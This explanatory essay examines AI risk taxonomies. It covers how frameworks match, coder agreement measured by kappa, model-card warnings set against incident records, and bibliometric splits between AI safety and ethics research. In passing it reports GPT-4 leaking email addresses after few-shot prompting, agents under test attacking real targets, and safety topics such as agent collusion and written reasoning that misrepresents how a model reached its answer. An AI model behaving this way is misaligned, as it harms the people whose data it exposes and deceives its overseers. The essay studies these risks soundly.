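A taxonomy helps readers compare evidence when writers use one word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens. Writers also use different words for the same risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares one narrow risk, the leaking of personal information, with entries in seven other frameworks. It rates four of the matches exact (including the one with the MIT repository), two close, and one, with the EU's AI Act, narrower. It then links the risk to published test results for an early version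 of GPT-4. The model never revealed email addresses from its context when simply asked, but it did so 51 per cent of the time after seeing one example of a model revealing such an address, and 84 per cent of the time after seeing three.

For a risk this concrete, the seven frameworks differ mostly in wording, and one test can work for all of them. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for a company that sells audits, they judged the matches themselves, and they picked a risk that is easy to define. A risk like "loss of human agency" would be much harder to match across frameworks, and even harder to test.

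### Would two people choose the same category?

A category is of little use if two careful people put the same case in different places. Percentages of agreement can mislead here, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

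Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into deliberate and accidental harm.

| | Coder B: deliberate | Coder B: accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: deliberate | 10 | 5 |
| Coder A: accidental | 5 | 80 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 incidents. Each calls 15 incidents deliberate and 85 accidental, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Agreement is lower in the rarer category. Of the 20 incidents that at least one coder called deliberate, they agreed on only half. A coder who called every incident accidental would still agree with coder A 85 per cent of the time, but with a kappa of zero.

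One person coded each risk in the repository and discussed doubtful ones with the team. Two reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 trial articles, but this did not test whether they would code risks the same way. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether outsiders can reliably sort new risks with their taxonomies.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* comes closest to such a test. It gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the definitions of the seven domains and had it sort the repository's risks. GPT-4o chose the same domain as the human coders 83 per cent of the time. If it used each domain about as often as they did, chance agreement would be about 17 per cent and kappa about 0.8, which is high for categories this broad. However, this compares only one model with one set of human codes, and two people might agree more or less often.

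The mismatches clustered in three categories. Of the risks that the human coders had placed elsewhere, GPT-4o put 32 under malicious use, 26 under misinformation and 22 under AI system safety. One disputed risk was that somebody uses a properly working system for a purpose its creators never intended, which GPT-4o classed as misuse and the human coders as system safety. The researchers argue that such cases are not really errors, because the categories overlap. That is reasonable, but if a risk fits two categories and the coder may choose only one, the published share of risks in each category depends partly on how coders make that choice.

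### Lists against incidents

The same team compared the risks developers warn about, the risks researchers list, and the harms that have occurred. The developers' warnings came from model cards, short documents that describe a model to prospective users, on the sharing site Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, but only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections just repeated the template's request for information. The remaining sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates. The researchers' list was an earlier version of the MIT repository with 967 risks. The harms came from 869 incidents, up to January 2025, in the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-edited collection based on news reports. The team used GPT-4o to classify each incident three times and kept any category that appeared in at least two of the results.

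| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly describe faults they can see while testing a model, such as biased output or trouble with long texts, and say very little about how others might misuse it. The team concludes that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use. The figures support this for developers, but the gap for researchers is small, at 17 per cent against 22 per cent of incidents. The kinds of misuse also differ. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15 per cent of all incidents, and disinformation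 and surveillance another 7 per cent, so weapons and cyberattacks account for almost none. In the 2026 repository, these three groups have nearly equal shares. Researchers seem to have underrated ordinary fraud, such as the use of deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

A list of risks should differ from a list of incidents because it is partly meant to identify disasters before they happen. Before 2025, AI systems that pursued their own goals accounted for less than 1 per cent of recorded incidents. Dropping the category because of that figure would have looked like a mistake by July 2026, when agents under test attacked real targets.

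News reports also favour some harms over others. A journalist can write about a scam on the day because it has a victim and a date, but a slow decline in the quality of office work has neither. The low share for socioeconomic harm is therefore weak evidence that researchers worry about it too much. Small shares are also sensitive to classification errors. Two per cent of 869 incidents is about 17, so the category would double if GPT-4o wrongly moved just two in every hundred of the other incidents into it.

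The distribution of risks also depends on the taxonomy. When the team sorted the developers' risks into the MIT domains, 44 per cent fell under discrimination and toxicity. When it sorted the same risks into DeepMind's categories, more than 62 per cent fell under the nearest equivalent, because DeepMind had no category for a model that simply works badly.

Starting from real incidents has not settled which feature to sort them by. Many general taxonomies began with incidents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026), which describes two schemes that people have used to label the same AI Incident Database. CSET's scheme sorts by harm, including whether it was tangible and whether it occurred or only might have. The other, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, sorts by the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical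 fault that caused the incident. A third scheme, built on a separate collection of more than 2,200 incidents, has nine kinds of harm and 69 subtypes.

### Two counts of research papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have counted papers twice. For their 2025 review, they searched two databases for work on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk, building on an earlier DeepMind scheme. The types were, from most to least common: noise and outliers, lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, shifting data and undesirable behaviour.

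The search word "robust" partly explains that order. The review also includes a test that relies less on categories chosen in advance, in which a program mapped which terms tend to occur in the same abstracts. The terms formed four clusters. The largest was about people, health and society. The others were about reinforcement learning, supervised learning (in which a model learns from labelled examples), and attacks on models and defences against them. Only the last closely matches one of the eight types of risk. Grouping by vocabulary therefore sorted many of the papers by technique. This was likely to happen because abstracts are full of technical terms, but it suggests that a taxonomy of risks comes more from readers than from the literature itself.

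In the 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI ethics with AI safety. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they combined the 383 papers from the earlier review with 1,397 from 35 laboratories and institutes and some individual researchers. They listed 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them then labelled each paper with up to three risks based on its title and abstract, first using the list for the paper's own field and then using both lists together.

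Some problems belonged almost entirely to one side. Only ethics papers dealt much with software that manages workers, the unequal effects of climate damage, or data collected without consent. Only safety papers dealt much with outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, AI systems that improve themselves, collusion between agents, or written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Seven problems turned up on both sides, usually with different emphases:

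| Shared problem | Emphasis in ethics papers | Emphasis in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Explanations that people can act on | Understanding a model's inner workings in order to control it |
| Misjudged requirements and abilities | Poor communication between people and AI, and bias that emerges in use | Mistakes in specifying the system |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Weak performance, misuse and dangerous abilities |
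| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undisclosed data | Where data came from, copyright and abusive content | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Distributional shift | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and other attacks |

Several of these rows seem to put the same problem in two categories. If a hospital's patients change, a diagnostic model may become less accurate for everyone and also less fair to the new patients, and the same monitoring would reveal both. The governance row, however, separates different kinds of work. A lawyer who wants someone to be liable for failures and an engineer who wants to prevent them will recommend different things, even if they agree about the danger.

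Ethics and safety papers also use different vocabulary for remedies. Distinctive terms in the ethics papers include participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects, and intersectional fairness, which concerns combinations of traits such as race and sex. Terms in the safety papers include circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a network produce an answer, machine unlearning, which removes something a model has learned, and monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

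The study classifies papers as "ethics" or "safety" by where they appeared, so it assumes the division whose contents it describes. DeepMind is one of the 35 organisations on the safety side, but its 2022 taxonomy of harms appeared at one of the two ethics conferences, so that paper qualifies for both fields. Because one person labelled all the papers, it is impossible to calculate a kappa, which measures agreement between labellers. Labelling every paper with both fields' lists was a sensible precaution because it allowed overlaps to be found.

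AI safety and AI ethics research are growing more alike, a finding that has attracted more hope than any other. A program turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers compared each safety paper with each ethics paper from the same year using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity has risen over the years. Safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper, but ethics papers have not moved towards safety in the same way.

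The researchers warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. The mix of safety papers has also changed. The 2025 review, which supplied many papers on noisy data, covered work only up to November 2023, so later safety papers come only from the chosen organisations. These include policy institutes such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose papers would resemble ethics papers in any year. The safety and ethics fields also turned to language models at about the same time. Checking whether papers by a fixed group of authors changed over time could separate these explanations from a real convergence.

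### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied who collaborates with whom, rather than how topics group together. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics.

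They checked the filtering carefully. On 225 papers that the team had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers, but also let in so many irrelevant ones that the team added the language model. Two people then judged 120 of the model's decisions. The reported "Cohen's kappa" of 0.925 is actually their plain rate of agreement (111 of 120 papers). If the two accepted a little over half of the papers, as the model did overall, the true kappa would be about 0.85, which is still good. But this check covers only whether a paper belongs in the study, not which camp it belongs to, which depends on the keywords.

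The safety keywords include "interpretability" and "explainability", although the 2026 comparison found that explaining what models do is a problem in both fields. A paper on explaining refused loans to applicants could therefore count as pure safety if it used none of the ethics terms. The ethics list includes "misinformation" and "copyright", and the safety list also includes "testing" and "validation".

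A paper is "pure" if all its keywords come from one list, and an author is pure if all their papers are. By this standard, 90.5 per cent of papers are pure. The network consists of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 27 per cent are pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed. These figures seem hard to reconcile with the claim that over four-fifths of collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

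Under the published definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because any keyword in it would have made one of them mixed. If the count had left out mixed authors, the share of links that stay within a camp would therefore be 100 per cent. Yet the published figures fit a count with only two camps. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' links and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' links stay inside their camp, or 2.77 safety links and 2.14 ethics links for every link across. That gives (2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1), which matches the 83.1 per cent reported. Presumably they assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp, or used a looser definition of "pure" than the one they published. In either case, the count probably includes many people who work on both subjects.

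The 83.1 per cent figure looks like a strong preference for co-authors in the same camp, since choosing at random between two camps of equal size would give about 50 per cent. But part of the difference is automatic, because co-authors get their labels partly from the paper they share. Suppose Ana and Ben each wrote three papers, including one about safety that they wrote together. A coin toss decides the subject of each of their other papers, and each author is labelled by the subject of most of their papers. Each has a three-in-four chance of being labelled "safety", so their labels match with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5 per cent, even though neither cares about the other's field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this breaks the automatic connection, so the test cannot correct for it. They could avoid the problem by labelling each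 pair of authors only from papers they did not write together.

Their other measures show a weaker divide. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, only slightly more than the 86.4 per cent found with shuffled labels. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people. About 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent expected from shuffled labels. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics are connected this closely. By this measure, a typical ethics researcher is slightly closer to people in safety than to others in ethics, probably because safety authors have a denser network of collaborators.

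The two camps are very likely real, since 83.1 per cent is well above anything the shared-paper effect produces in the example. It is unclear how deep the divide is, because specialists in most sciences write mainly with others in their own specialty, and nobody has yet run the same count on a comparable pair of fields, such as computer vision and language processing.
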